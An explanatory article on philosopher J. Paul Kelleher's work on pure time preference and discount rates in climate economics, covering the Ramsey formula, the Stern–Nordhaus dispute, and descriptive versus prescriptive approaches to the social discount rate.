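# J. Paul Kelleher on pure time preference and discounting the far future

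## Kelleher's work and how economists discount the future

J. Paul Kelleher is a philosopher and bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who works on the ethics of climate change economics. Much of his writing is about whether, when a policy has costs now and helps people much later, the later benefits may count for less because they come later. Economists usually give later benefits less weight by applying a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which they reduce future costs and benefits before comparing them with present ones. Most of the harm from today's emissions lies decades or centuries ahead, so a small change in the discount rate can determine whether an analysis favors cutting emissions quickly or waiting.

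Kelleher studied philosophy at Colgate University (BA, 2001) and Cornell (PhD, 2008), and held a postdoctoral fellowship in Harvard's Program in Ethics & Health, according to an older University of Wisconsin–Madison profile, *J. Paul Kelleher*. At Wisconsin he works in medical history and bioethics and has a second appointment in philosophy. The university's department page, also called *J. Paul Kelleher*, lists him as a professor. The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, elected him a fellow in 2019 (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Kelleher joins exclusive company as Hastings Center Fellow*, 2019).

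His earlier papers include "Beneficence, Justice, and Health Care" (2014) and "Capabilities versus Resources" (2015). In 2017 he published two papers on discounting. In *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, he argued that giving less weight to future well-being might still be defensible in some circumstances. In *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, he discussed the debate over whether ethics or markets should set the discount rate. In 2021 he co-wrote the *Nature* article "Eight Priorities for Calculating the Social Cost of Carbon" with the economist Gernot Wagner and seven others. The title of his book, *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Oxford University Press, 2025), refers to the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, expressed as a sum of money today. In Marshal Zeringue's blog post *J. Paul Kelleher's "The Social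 Cost of Carbon"* (2025), Kelleher warned that the book is "not an easy read for the layperson". He said its main constructive proposal is that climate economists should build their models on a theorem by John Harsanyi, which derives a broadly utilitarian way of ranking outcomes from a set of axioms.

### From a path to a score

Climate economists usually begin with paths. A path is a series of numbers, C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on, each giving the average consumption per person in one year, where consumption means the goods and services people enjoy. Policies put the world on different paths. With no new climate policy, consumption might run slightly higher for some decades and then fall behind; with strong policy it starts lower and ends higher. To say which path is better, economists need a formula that turns each whole path into a single score. Kelleher calls it a value function (V), and many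 economists call it a social welfare function. The standard one is:

V = U(C₀) + U(C₁)/(1+ρ) + U(C₂)/(1+ρ)² + …

For each year, the function U converts consumption into well-being. Well-being rises with consumption, but more and more slowly, because an extra dollar does less for someone who already has plenty. V then multiplies each year's well-being by 1/(1+ρ)^t, where t is the number of years from now, and adds up the results. The path with the highest total ranks first.

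The rate of pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which the weight given to well-being falls the later it occurs. If ρ is zero, every year's well-being counts in full. If ρ is 1%, well-being a century from now counts for about 37% as much as the same well-being today, and at 2%, it counts for about 14% as much.

This simplified formula holds population constant, though fuller versions multiply each year's well-being by the number of people alive. It also uses averages, as if everyone alive in a given year consumed the same amount. Kelleher (2024) adopts this assumption in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* but calls it "obviously false". Kelleher's chapter *The Social Cost of Carbon from Theory to Trump* describes two alternatives to the formula. "Prioritarian" functions give extra weight to gains for people who have less well-being, while the economists Humberto Llavador,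 John Roemer and Joaquim Silvestre rank paths by how the worst-off generation fares. On their approach, a large gain to a rich generation cannot make up for a small loss to the poorest one.

Once economists have settled on a V that adds up gains and losses, they can use it to calculate the social cost of carbon. As Kelleher describes the method, they first use V to score the path the world would follow without further climate policy. They then add one ton of carbon dioxide today, work out how consumption changes in every later year, and measure how far the score drops. Next, they return to the original path, remove one dollar of consumption today, and measure that drop. The social cost of carbon is the first drop divided by the second. If the extra ton lowers V fifty times as much as the missing dollar does, the social cost of carbon is $50.

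### The Ramsey formula

Policy studies mostly report costs and benefits in money, so the rate economists argue about is usually the consumption discount rate (δ), the yearly rate at which an extra unit of consumption loses weight in the evaluation. This rate, often called the social discount rate, differs from ρ, which applies to well-being, and V connects the two.

Suppose the world gives up one dollar of consumption this year and invests it. How much must come back next year for V to end up exactly where it was? One dollar is not enough, for two reasons. V gives next year's well-being slightly less weight, so the investment has to produce ρ percent more well-being to make up for the delay. And if consumption is growing, people next year will be a little richer, so each dollar they receive produces a little less well-being. How much less depends on how fast consumption per person grows (g)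 and how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer (η, the Greek letter eta). The shortfall is roughly η times g. For small percentages the two adjustments simply add:

δ = ρ + ηg

This is the Ramsey formula, named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and economist whose 1928 paper on saving began this approach. If ρ is 1%, η is 2 and g is 2%, then δ is 5%, and the dollar invested must return at least $1.05. Kelleher describes δ as a hurdle rate: an investment moves the world to a higher-ranked path only if its return clears that rate.

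The three inputs differ in kind. The growth rate g is a forecast, which can turn out to be wrong. The parameter η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. A dollar is worth half as much to a person with twice the consumption if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. Some economists also use η to express an aversion to inequality, which makes it partly a moral choice. The rate ρ sets the relative weight of equal amounts of well-being at different dates.

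Economists attach Ramsey's name to a second equation, and Kelleher thinks the shared name causes trouble. Under what he calls the Ramsey rule, the return on investment equals ρ + ηg along the highest-ranked path, because otherwise investing a little more or less would raise the score. The formula follows from V alone. Treating the rule as advice about how much to save or invest requires the further assumption that V's ranking includes everything that matters to the decision. An economist can therefore accept the formula and still deny that V's ranking should settle policy.

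### Two reasons to discount

The formula combines two separate reasons for discounting into one number. The ηg term reflects how rich people will be. A dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, so if our descendants are richer than we are, a dollar will do less good for them than for us. Most philosophers accept this reasoning, which would also apply between two people alive today. But if climate damage made later generations poorer than we are, g would be negative and δ could fall below zero, so that a future dollar would count for more than a present one.

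Most philosophers reject the ρ part. Kelleher illustrates its effect with a simple example. If one person alive today loses a unit of well-being and another person alive today gains one, V does not change. If the person who gains the unit lives in the future instead, a positive ρ makes V fall, although the gain is exactly as large as the loss. Ramsey himself called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible". Nicholas Stern's *Stern Review* (2007), a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, quotes him and other economists who agreed, including Arthur Pigou, Roy Harrod and Robert Solow.

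A philosopher who rejects pure time preference can still accept a positive discount rate. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found strong support among philosophers for a social discount rate of 2%, which most economists also back. The sample was small, with 29 philosophers who had expertise in discounting, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. A philosopher can reach 2% from growth alone, for example with ρ at zero, η at 1 and g at 2%.

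### Stern's rate and Nordhaus's

The amount worth paying today to prevent $1,000 of climate damage 100 years from now depends on the discount rate. Stern's rate is effectively 1.4%, so the amount is $1,000 divided by 1.014 a hundred times, or about $249. Kelleher attributes a rate of roughly 6% to William Nordhaus, the economist behind the widely used climate model DICE. At 6%, the amount is about $3.

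That is a gap of more than eighty to one for the same damage on the same date. Kelleher puts it at a hundred to one, which is the ratio if interest compounds continuously instead of once a year. The 6% rate comes from Nordhaus's work in the 2000s. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus have since revised the model's discount rates, among many other changes, and their estimate of the social cost of carbon rose sharply. At the 2% rate in the philosophers' survey, the $1,000 comes to about $138.

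In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist and one of Stern's critics, broke both rates into their components. He guessed that most economists would be content with what he called a "trio of twos", which gives 6%, and added that quite different values give the same result.

| Values | ρ | η | g | δ | $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
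|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about $249 |
| Weitzman's "trio of twos" | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | about $3 |
| Weitzman's variant without pure time preference | 0% | 3 | 2% | 6% | about $3 |

The last row shows that someone who gives future well-being its full weight can still arrive at 6%, by expecting healthy growth and holding that extra money does little for the rich. Pure time preference explains the smaller part of the difference between the first two rows. On Stern's numbers, people a century from now are about 3.6 times as rich as we are, which brings the $1,000 down to $275, and his ρ takes off about another $26. On the trio of twos, people are about seven times as rich and an extra dollar loses value faster as they get richer, so growth alone brings the $1,000 down to about $19, and ρ then cuts that to roughly $3. Growth and η account for a factor of about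 fourteen between the two results, and ρ for a factor of between six and seven.

A factor of six or seven is still enough to change a policy verdict, and the two together reverse it. Weitzman imagined spending 1% of today's output to prevent damage worth 5% of output a century from now. The benefits are 4.5 times the costs with Stern's values, but only about a tenth of the costs with the trio of twos.

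### Extinction as a reason for a positive ρ

Stern sets ρ at 0.1% rather than zero to account for the chance that there will be no later people. In the *Stern Review*, the discount factor for a given year is the probability that humanity still exists in that year. A meteorite, for example, might destroy the world before a policy's benefits arrive, leaving nobody to receive them. Stern holds that if a future generation does exist, it has the same moral claim on us as the present one.

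So a positive ρ need not mean discounting the future simply because it is in the future. Someone who thinks all well-being matters equally, whenever it occurs, still has reason to give less weight to benefits that may never reach anyone. Kelleher reads Stern this way, and notes that the approach is consistent with a rate of exactly zero as long as the analysis accounts for extinction risk elsewhere.

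This justification supports only low values of ρ. A rate of 0.1% a year already implies an almost 10% chance of extinction within a century, which Stern concedes "seems high", since at that level of risk humanity's survival so far would be remarkable. A rate of 1% implies a 63% chance, and 1.5% implies 78%. The 2% in Weitzman's trio would give humanity about a one in seven chance of surviving another century, but Weitzman based it instead on the preference for earlier over later benefits that people show when they save and invest. Stern's ρ also covers only dangers unrelated to the policy under study. If cutting emissions changed the odds of human survival, a fixed ρ would miss that effect, and the analyst would have to model it directly.

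Suppose an economist uses a ρ of 2%, and a tenth of a point is a fair allowance for extinction. The other 1.9 points give less weight to people who will exist, whose lives our actions will affect, and whose well-being is as real as ours. That remainder needs a moral defence, and Kelleher considers whether it has one in his 2017 paper on pure time preference.

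## Whether future well-being may count for less

At a ρ of 1%, a policy that takes one unit of well-being from people today must give about 2.7 units to people a century from now for V to rank it as an improvement. Kelleher wrote in 2024 that a positive ρ "discriminates against future well-being", because it holds policies that help later people to a higher standard. In his 2017 paper, though, he partly defended economists who use a positive ρ, arguing that the usual philosophical objection attributes to them a commitment they need not accept.

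### The case for a zero rate

In "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit ask us to imagine learning at 21 that we will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted more dessert. Over 2,000 years, a ρ of 1% cuts the weight of a death to less than one part in 400 million, so the dessert could easily outweigh the death. Parfit also noted that nobody thinks an injury matters a little less for every yard between the victim and us, and he saw no reason to treat years differently.

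Simon Caney, a political philosopher, argues that when someone is born is the wrong sort of fact to make their interests matter less. John Broome, a philosopher who used to teach economics, argues that, from no one's point of view in particular, a year of happy life adds the same amount to the goodness of the world whether it falls in this century or a later one.

John Rawls held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a generation takes unfair advantage of its place in time if it discounts later people's well-being. He thought economists do so to avoid a consequence of utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much total well-being as possible. Utilitarianism can require poor early generations to save heavily for richer later ones, and a positive ρ reduces the required saving to a tolerable level. Rawls thought that anyone who needs this adjustment has started from the wrong theory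 and should replace it.

### The case against a zero rate

Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, took the sacrifice problem more seriously as a reason for discounting. Suppose the present generation, and no other, can make an investment that pays a small return every year forever. If ρ is zero, the returns add up to an infinite amount of well-being, however small each one is. It is therefore better, according to V, for the present generation to keep giving up a little more until it has almost nothing left.

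At a ρ of 1%, a gain of one unit of well-being every year forever, starting next year, is worth 100 units today. The investment is worth making only if its yearly return exceeds 1% of the well-being given up for it. With Stern's 0.1% allowance for extinction, the total is also finite, but the same gain is worth 1,000 units today, so V can still require large sacrifices today.

Arrow did not think that anyone is morally required to do this much. He drew on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea of a prerogative, which permits people to give their own interests extra weight and so to do less than would be best overall. Arrow applied this idea to whole generations and tentatively suggested a ρ of about 1%.

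William Nordhaus made a similar complaint about the *Stern Review*. He imagined a flaw in the climate system that would reduce each year's consumption by 0.1%, starting in 2200 and lasting forever. Stern's values would justify giving up as much as 56% of one year's world consumption today to prevent it. The result comes almost entirely from ρ. With η at 1, losing 0.1% of consumption reduces well-being by the same amount however rich people have become, so growth does not shrink the loss. Raising ρ from 0.1% to 1% lowers the 56% figure to about 1.5%.

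Kelleher and Wagner (2018) recount in *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics* that philosophers generally praised the *Stern Review* and many economists attacked it. They quote Nordhaus's remark that Stern wrote from the vantage point of a world planner, "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

### Ranking outcomes and ranking choices

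Kelleher thinks the two camps often rank paths by different standards. Broome reads V as a goodness ordering, a ranking of paths by how good they make the world. An economist can instead use V to rank paths by what we ought to do, all things considered. Kelleher calls this a Dasgupta-Koopmans ordering, after the economists Partha Dasgupta and Tjalling Koopmans.

A familiar case from moral philosophy shows how the two rankings can differ. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and could save them all by killing one healthy visitor. Five survivors and one death make a better outcome than one survivor and five deaths, so a goodness ordering puts the killing first. Most people think the surgeon must not do it, even though more people would survive, so a ranking of what the surgeon ought to do puts the killing last.

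The surgeon's reason not to kill is agent-relative, meaning that it applies to the surgeon because the surgeon would be the killer. Agent-relative reasons can also permit favoritism, as when parents spend money on their own child even though it would do more good for a stranger's child. Arrow's argument relies on a permission of this kind. He could agree that the world would be better if the present generation gave up nearly everything and still deny that people are required to do so.

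This changes what counts as evidence about ρ. Koopmans wanted economists to work out what following a value function would require of each generation before committing to it. An outrageous demand is a reason to change V if V is meant to determine what we should do. But it is no objection if V only measures goodness, because the best outcome may require more sacrifice than anyone has a duty to make.

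Kelleher concedes that ρ should be zero in a goodness ordering, so future well-being adds as much to the goodness of the world as present well-being does. This is most of what Broome, his opponent here, wanted to establish. Kelleher claims only that the concession leaves the question about action open. In *Discounting Well-Being*, he takes his main distinctions about discounting from Broome's work, with a few refinements.

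Agent-relative reasons do not all favor the present, however. The economist William Cline has pointed out that harming future people is worse than failing to help them. A generation that declines to make Arrow's investment fails to help its descendants, but one that emits carbon dioxide harms them by damaging the conditions in which they will live. A Dasgupta-Koopmans ordering has to include both our permission to look after ourselves and our reason not to harm later people, and the two conflict in climate policy.

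V depends only on levels of consumption and their dates, so with a single ρ it gives the same score to a poor future that we caused and an equally poor future that we merely failed to prevent. To respect Cline's point, an economist would have to use a different ρ for different kinds of policy, or add limits on harm that are separate from V.

### Past people and changing verdicts

Discounting also has odd results when applied to the past. If well-being loses 1% of its weight with each passing year, a happy year in 1880 counts for more than four times as much as an equally happy year now, which hardly anyone believes.

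The discounter can avoid this by starting the count afresh in each generation and giving past well-being no bonus. But then rankings change merely because time passes. Suppose one path contains an extra unit of well-being today and another contains two extra units a century from now. At a ρ of 1%, the two later units are worth about 0.74 of a unit today, so we rank the first path higher. People living a century from now, who count their own well-being and ours in full, will rank the second path higher. They will know nothing about the two paths that we do not know, so if both generations are judging how good the world is, at least one of them is mistaken.

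These objections seem decisive against a positive ρ in a goodness ordering, but Kelleher need not resist them because he already sets ρ to zero there. They are much weaker against one in a ranking of what to do. That ranking needs no weight for Victorian well-being, because none of our options affects anyone who lived in 1880. A change of verdict between generations is no more puzzling than a disagreement between two parents who each ought to rescue their own child first.

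But the same reply doesn't explain why the discount should grow with time. Even if we may favor ourselves over people living 100 or 200 years from now, it does not follow that we should favor the nearer group over the more distant one. Yet a ρ of 1% counts the nearer group's well-being at 37% of ours and the more distant group's at 14%. Parfit objected similarly to the argument from sacrifice, saying that if we think no generation has to give up more than a certain amount, we should say so and stop pretending that later benefits count for less each year. Closer ties to nearer descendants might explain a gradual decline, an idea Mogensen examines in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*.

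### The volcano

Broome thinks economists worried about sacrifice are adjusting the wrong parameter. In a growing economy, later people are richer, and η already gives less weight to each extra dollar they receive. That limits the sacrifice V can require of us, even if ρ is zero.

In a textbook model of saving where investments always earn the same return and ρ is zero, the path that V ranks highest has society saving a share of its income equal to 1/η. If η is 1, society saves everything, which is absurd. The share falls to two thirds when η is 1.5, a half when it is 2 and a third when it is 3. A third is still a lot, but an economist who finds it excessive can raise η further without discounting anyone's well-being.

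This protection depends on later people being richer. Kelleher replies with a case in which they are not. Suppose a volcano will erupt 183 years from now and permanently damage the economy unless people pay to prevent it. The numbers are illustrative. If people do not prevent it, consumption per person is 100 until the eruption and 60 every year after. If they do, it is 68 throughout. People before the eruption give up almost a third of their consumption so that people after it can have 68 instead of 60.

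With η at 2, the well-being a person gets from consumption C is −1/C, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. Prevention therefore lowers well-being by 1/68 − 1/100, or about 0.0047 units, in each year before the eruption. It raises well-being by 1/60 − 1/68, or about 0.0020 units, in each year after it. So it takes about 2.4 later years to make up for each earlier one, or roughly 440 years to make up for all 183. If humanity lasts longer than about 620 years from now, prevention ranks higher.

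| ρ | η | When prevention ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | if humanity lasts more than about 620 years |
| 0% | 3 | if humanity lasts more than about 530 years |
| 0.1% | 2 | if humanity lasts more than about 840 years |
| 1% | 2 or 3 | never |

Raising η in this case increases our sacrifice, although Broome relies on η to limit it. A higher η gives more weight to the poorest people, who here are those living on 60 after the eruption. Prevention then needs about 90 fewer years to come out ahead.

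At a ρ of 1%, business as usual is the better choice even if humanity lasts forever, because the costs of prevention are about twelve times the benefits when η is 2. Business as usual is also better at any ρ above roughly 0.2%. This is not so at Stern's 0.1%, so an allowance for extinction of that size only delays the point at which prevention becomes the better choice.

The case is a good answer to Broome. If people before the eruption may refuse to give up a third of their consumption, η cannot explain why, and Kelleher concludes that pure time preference might still be defensible in some circumstances. But the case gives weaker support for using ρ to represent that permission. Suppose we triple the weight of well-being over the next 30 years, as a crude prerogative for people now alive, and count everyone later in full. With η at 2, prevention is still better if humanity lasts more than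 about 770 years, which is about 150 years longer than it would need to last without the extra weight. With a ρ of 1%, prevention is never better, however long humanity lasts, because the weight of later generations keeps falling toward zero.

A limit on sacrifice would handle the case more directly. We could give everyone's well-being full weight and still hold that no generation has to give up a third of its consumption to spare others a disaster it did not cause. Whether a generation caused the disaster matters for climate change. Nobody is responsible for the volcano, so refusing to pay for prevention is a failure to help. A generation that keeps burning fossil fuels is doing more than failing to help, so even a reader who favors business as usual in the volcano case need not favor it for emissions.

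In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Tarsney (2017) would abandon the social discount rate for climate policy, calling it "unhelpful and misleading". He rejects both the ethical arguments for pure time preference and using time as a stand-in for economic growth. His paper appeared in the same volume of *Economics and Philosophy* as Kelleher's.

### Whether economics can rank anything but goodness

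Kelleher closes the 2017 paper with an argument that could undo his qualified defense. The argument draws on the 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The report's chapter on ethics, which Broome helped to write, separates questions about value from those about justice and rights. According to the chapter, economic methods are suited to measuring and adding up well-being but poorly suited to dealing with rights and justice.

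If that is correct, economists cannot build a Dasgupta-Koopmans ordering with their usual tools, because their value functions can only rank paths by goodness. Kelleher has already granted that ρ is zero in a goodness ordering, so it would have to be zero in economics too. Agent-relative reasons would still matter to policy, but someone would have to weigh them separately, after the economist had finished. Kelleher does not endorse the argument, but he says that, if sound, it is a decisive objection to pure time preference as much of welfare economics now uses it.

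An economist could reply that a value function is only a formula, which people may use to represent any consistent ranking. This is true of a ranking that merely favors the present, but it is harder to defend for one that includes everything relevant to what we ought to do, because V contains no information about who caused what.

Kelleher returns to the subject in a chapter of the 2025 book titled "Normative Abridgement and Pure Time Discounting". Earlier in the book, according to his account for Zeringue, he considers an argument for discounting based on uncertainty. The book's general conclusion is close to the IPCC's view of economics. Kelleher argues that no version of the social cost of carbon can capture all the ethical considerations that bear on climate policy, though some versions are still useful.

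Harsanyi's theorem, which the book recommends as the foundation for V, bears on the choice of ρ too. Mill, Sidgwick and other utilitarians had taken it for granted that we should add up different people's well-being, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out, and Harsanyi supplied the arguments. His theorem starts from three conditions:

- Each person's good under risk follows the standard rules of expected utility, which multiply the value of each possible result by its probability.
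- Society's ranking follows the same rules.
- If one option is better for some people and worse for nobody, society ranks it higher, and if two options are equally good for everyone, society ranks them equally.

Harsanyi proved that society's ranking must then be a weighted sum of individual well-being. To see why, suppose one option uses a coin toss to give one unit of well-being to either Ann or Bob and nothing to the other. A second option gives each of them half a unit for certain. The two options are equally good for each person, so society must rank them equally. It cannot rank the second option higher for being more equal, as a prioritarian would want to.

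The theorem does not determine the weights. Weights that fall by 1% with each later generation satisfy all three conditions, and so do equal weights. To reach a ρ of zero, an economist must also require impartiality between people born at different times. So Kelleher's support for Harsanyi does not by itself commit him to a zero rate, and the title of the book's fourth chapter, "A Foundation for (Discounted) Utilitarian Social Welfare Functions", is consistent with a zero or a positive rate.

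The third condition, however, conflicts with the surgeon's duty not to kill. Suppose six people know that five of them will need organs and one will be healthy, but not which one. Each has a five in six chance of living if surgeons may kill the healthy person, and a one in six chance if they may not. Allowing the killing is better for all six in advance, so Harsanyi's third condition requires society to rank it above forbidding the killing.

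An economist who bases V on Harsanyi's theorem therefore cannot also include in it a strict duty not to harm, of the sort that Cline's point suggests we owe to future people. Such a V could still include a positive ρ, but it would then reflect our permission to favor ourselves but omit our duty not to harm others, which is a strange basis for deciding what we ought to do about emissions. It is more natural to read this V as a ranking of goodness, and for that ranking Kelleher accepts a ρ of zero.

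## Where climate discount rates should come from

To analyze a climate policy, economists need a figure for δ, the consumption discount rate. Many think it should come from financial markets, not from arguments about what we owe to future people. In a 2017 article for a Georgetown law journal, Kelleher distinguished five approaches and argued that some of the disagreement between economists and philosophers disappears once each side says what its discount rate is for.

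The names for the two sides come from an IPCC report of the mid-1990s. Prescriptivists choose ρ and η by ethical argument and calculate δ from them. Descriptivists set δ equal to the return on actual investments and then look for values of ρ and η that fit. They cannot determine which pair to use from the return alone, because more than one pair can fit it, as Weitzman's two ways of reaching 6% show.

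| Approach | Purpose of the discount rate | Source of the rate | Kelleher's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity cost | To check whether an ordinary investment would do better | Markets | Rejects it |
| Potential Pareto improvement | To check whether winners could compensate losers | Markets | Rejects it |
| Revealed preference | To rank paths by the preferences of people now alive | Markets | Compatible with the two below |
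| Goodness | To rank paths by how good they make the world | Ethics | Compatible |
| Everything relevant | To rank paths by what we ought to do | Ethics | Compatible |

### What else the money could do

Suppose a government can spend $100 today on a climate project that will produce $1,000 of benefits in 100 years. If it invests the $100 at 6% instead, it will have about $33,900 by then. It would need to invest only $2.95 to have $1,000. Discounting the project's benefits at 6% is a quick way to make this comparison, since it gives a present value of $2.95, far below the project's $100 cost. Nordhaus sometimes defends market rates this way.

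But the 6% is only what the investor earns. If the $100 helps to build a coal plant, its emissions harm other people, and the 6% doesn't account for that harm. Kelleher takes this objection from Broome and considers it decisive. Economists cannot fix the problem just by subtracting the harm from the return. Greenhouse gases do harm over centuries, so economists would first need a discount rate to add up the harm, and the market return was supposed to supply that rate.

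Suppose the $100 investment also causes $200,000 of damage 200 years from now. Discounted back to year 100 at 6%, the damage comes to about $590, and the investment still easily beats the climate project. At Stern's 1.4%, the damage comes to about $49,800, which is more than the $33,900 the investment has grown to by then.

Kelleher agrees that opportunity costs matter, but he would count them directly. He would treat the consumption that the market investment would have produced as a cost of the climate project, and any harm the investment would have done as a loss of consumption in the year the harm would have occurred. The economist still needs a discount rate to compare consumption in different years, and has to find it somewhere else.

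### Whether the winners could pay the losers

Another defense of market rates comes from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Analysts who use it try to avoid weighing one person's well-being against another's, so they look for potential Pareto improvements, which are changes that would let the winners fully compensate the losers and still gain.

Suppose people today would want $5 in return for emitting one ton less. Later people cannot pay us directly, but a government could borrow $5, pay us, and leave later people to repay the loan. At 6% interest they would owe about $1,700 after a century. They are better off only if the cut in emissions is worth more than that to them, and discounting their gain at 6% tests whether it is. The method does not assume that later people ought to pay. If they have a right to an undamaged atmosphere, the economist can ask whether we could afford to buy their consent,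 using the same interest rate.

Kelleher calls this approach Goulder-Williams descriptivism, after the economists Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams, who suggested that it explains Nordhaus's choice of rates. He finds some support for this in Nordhaus's review of Stern. Nordhaus describes a plan in which the present generation cuts emissions, borrows to cover its losses and passes on the debt, and he argues that his recommended cuts would leave later generations better off even after repaying it. The US government's Interagency Working Group on the Social Cost of Carbon was more explicit, citing the compensation test in 2010 as a reason for using market rates.

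Kelleher rejects the test because it requires only that winners could compensate losers, not that they do. Suppose we gain $10 by emitting and cause $1,000 of damage in 100 years. Emitting passes the test, since $2.95 invested now at 6% would cover the damage. But if nobody invests the money, later people suffer the damage without compensation.

The test is also an unreliable measure of whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers. Kelleher cites a 1974 proof by the economist Robin Boadway that a policy can pass the conventional test even when full compensation is impossible. Sometimes both a change and its reversal pass, so a government can't use the test to choose between them.

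### Three rates for three questions

Interest rates also provide some evidence about the preferences of people alive today. Savers want a reward for waiting, and credit card borrowers pay high interest to spend sooner. An economist could use that evidence to rank paths by how well they satisfy the present generation's preferences. Weitzman had something like this in mind when he accused Stern of imposing his own values on everyone else.

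But people mostly save and borrow for their own benefit, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they think we owe later generations. Stern made this point, and Kelleher considers it a strong argument. Researchers could ask people directly, for example in focus groups, but Kelleher knew of no such work large enough for policy analysis.

Markets also offer more than one rate. Kelleher and Wagner report that US government bonds have returned about 1.6% a year since 1871 and stocks about 6.4%. Preventing $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about $204 today at the bond rate, but only about $2 at the stock rate.

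Kelleher thinks an economist who relies on revealed preferences has only one good reply to the moral objection, which is that the ranking describes what living people want and does not try to determine what is right. Such a ranking is compatible with a ranking of paths by goodness, and with one based on everything relevant to what we should do. The same person could produce all three, with a different discount rate for each. Kelleher believes that Stern and Dasgupta, who both choose rates by ethical argument, have talked past each other by arguing about "the" discount rate when Stern was ranking paths by goodness and Dasgupta by everything relevant to what we should do.

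The approaches can work together. Kelleher describes a proposal by the environmental economists David Pearce, Edward Barbier and Anil Markandya. They would first decide what future people have a right to, and then use the preferences of people now alive to choose among the paths that respect those rights.

Without some such arrangement, compatible rankings can still favor different policies, and a government can adopt only one. Learning that 6% is the answer to one question and 1.4% the answer to another does not help a finance minister much. Kelleher's distinctions do show that descriptivists who want their rate to decide policy would have to argue that the preferences of living people should settle how we treat later people. This is a moral claim, which interest rates cannot establish.

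### Nordhaus and the missing market

In 2017 Kelleher thought Nordhaus might be looking for potential Pareto improvements. In a 2024 draft chapter for a Routledge companion to the philosophy of time, Kelleher instead suggests that Nordhaus wants to find the outcome that a well-functioning market would have produced if people in different centuries could trade with one another.

Later people might be willing to give up some wealth for a better climate, and we might be willing to emit less if they paid us enough. Since we cannot make that bargain, both sides can end up worse off than they need to be. An outcome is Pareto efficient if we cannot give some people an outcome they prefer without giving others one they like less. In theory, a government can achieve an efficient outcome by taxing emissions and moving wealth between generations. The tax on a ton of carbon dioxide should equal the total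 that later people would pay to prevent its emission, converted into today's money. Interest rates are the right conversion rates because they are the terms on which people already trade present dollars for future ones.

Nordhaus's model contains a formula with the same form as V, but on this reading its counterpart to ρ describes how much less people care about their children than about themselves, and how much less again about their grandchildren. Under certain assumptions, every efficient outcome maximizes some version of the formula. An economist can therefore use the formula to find an efficient outcome without claiming that later well-being matters less.

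If this is what Nordhaus is doing, the usual philosophical criticism of him does not apply. Even a proof that all well-being matters equally would not show that he made a mistake, because he was not ranking paths by how good they are.

Nordhaus's use of today's interest rates still needs defending, because the method calls for the rates an efficient economy would have, and ours is inefficient. He assumes that the actual economy maximizes the same formula as an efficient one would, except that it cannot cut emissions. He fits the formula to observed interest rates and growth, then allows emissions cuts and calculates the efficient path.

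Kelleher mainly criticizes Nordhaus's choice of target. Many outcomes are efficient, and which one a market reaches depends on who owns what at the start. Nordhaus assumes that the present generation may pollute as much as it likes. Suppose we would give up one ton of emissions for $30, and later people, who have no right to stop us, can offer only the equivalent of $20. We would then emit the ton. If they owned the atmosphere, they would be richer and might refuse to sell us permission for less than $50. We would not pay that much, so we would not emit the ton. Both results are efficient. According to Kelleher, Nordhaus never really defends giving the present generation the right to pollute, and several theories of what we owe to future generations conflict with it.

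Nordhaus also recommends the emissions tax without any transfer of wealth from later people to us, so we bear the cost of cutting emissions. In a working market, later people would pay us to emit less, and we would gain from the trade. Some philosophers might welcome his policy's result, but it is not the market outcome that was supposed to justify his discount rate.

### What an analysis may recommend

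Ethical reasoning can enter an economic analysis at several points, and Kelleher and Wagner distinguish three kinds of prescriptivism:

- Parameter prescriptivism holds that moral reasoning should set ρ and η.
- Axiom prescriptivism holds that abstract reasoning, and not observed behavior, should determine the axioms that give V its form.
- Policy prescriptivism holds that the results of an economic analysis are recommendations, like a doctor's prescription.

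Economists often object to parameter prescriptivism while relying on the other two. Kelleher and Wagner find that combination hard to defend. The Ramsey formula depends on a V that adds up well-being across time, and economists justify this with axioms such as Harsanyi's or Koopmans's. People's actual choices often violate those axioms. An economist who accepts the axioms anyway, because they seem reasonable, needs to explain why the same kind of reasoning should not influence ρ and η.

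One possible explanation appeals to democracy. Theory would supply the form of V, and the public's preferences would supply the numbers. Broome replies that experts in a democracy may also try to persuade people to change their preferences. Kelleher and Wagner think economists can legitimately do either. But they think an economist who takes ρ and η from observed behavior and excludes moral reasoning can use the analysis to inform policy and should not use it to recommend a policy, because how people treat the future does not by itself show how they ought to treat it.

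They allow an exception for policies that people choose through a fair democratic process, which plausibly should go ahead. This exception does not justify using market rates, because people who buy bonds are not voting on climate policy.

Kelleher and Wagner think Stern and Nordhaus both drew stronger conclusions than their analyses supported. Stern acknowledged that his value function could not account for the ethics of how outcomes come about, but still concluded that strong action was "clearly warranted". Nordhaus pointed out that other ethical views would lead to very different policies, but then described a policy that allows 3.4°C of warming by 2200 as "optimal".

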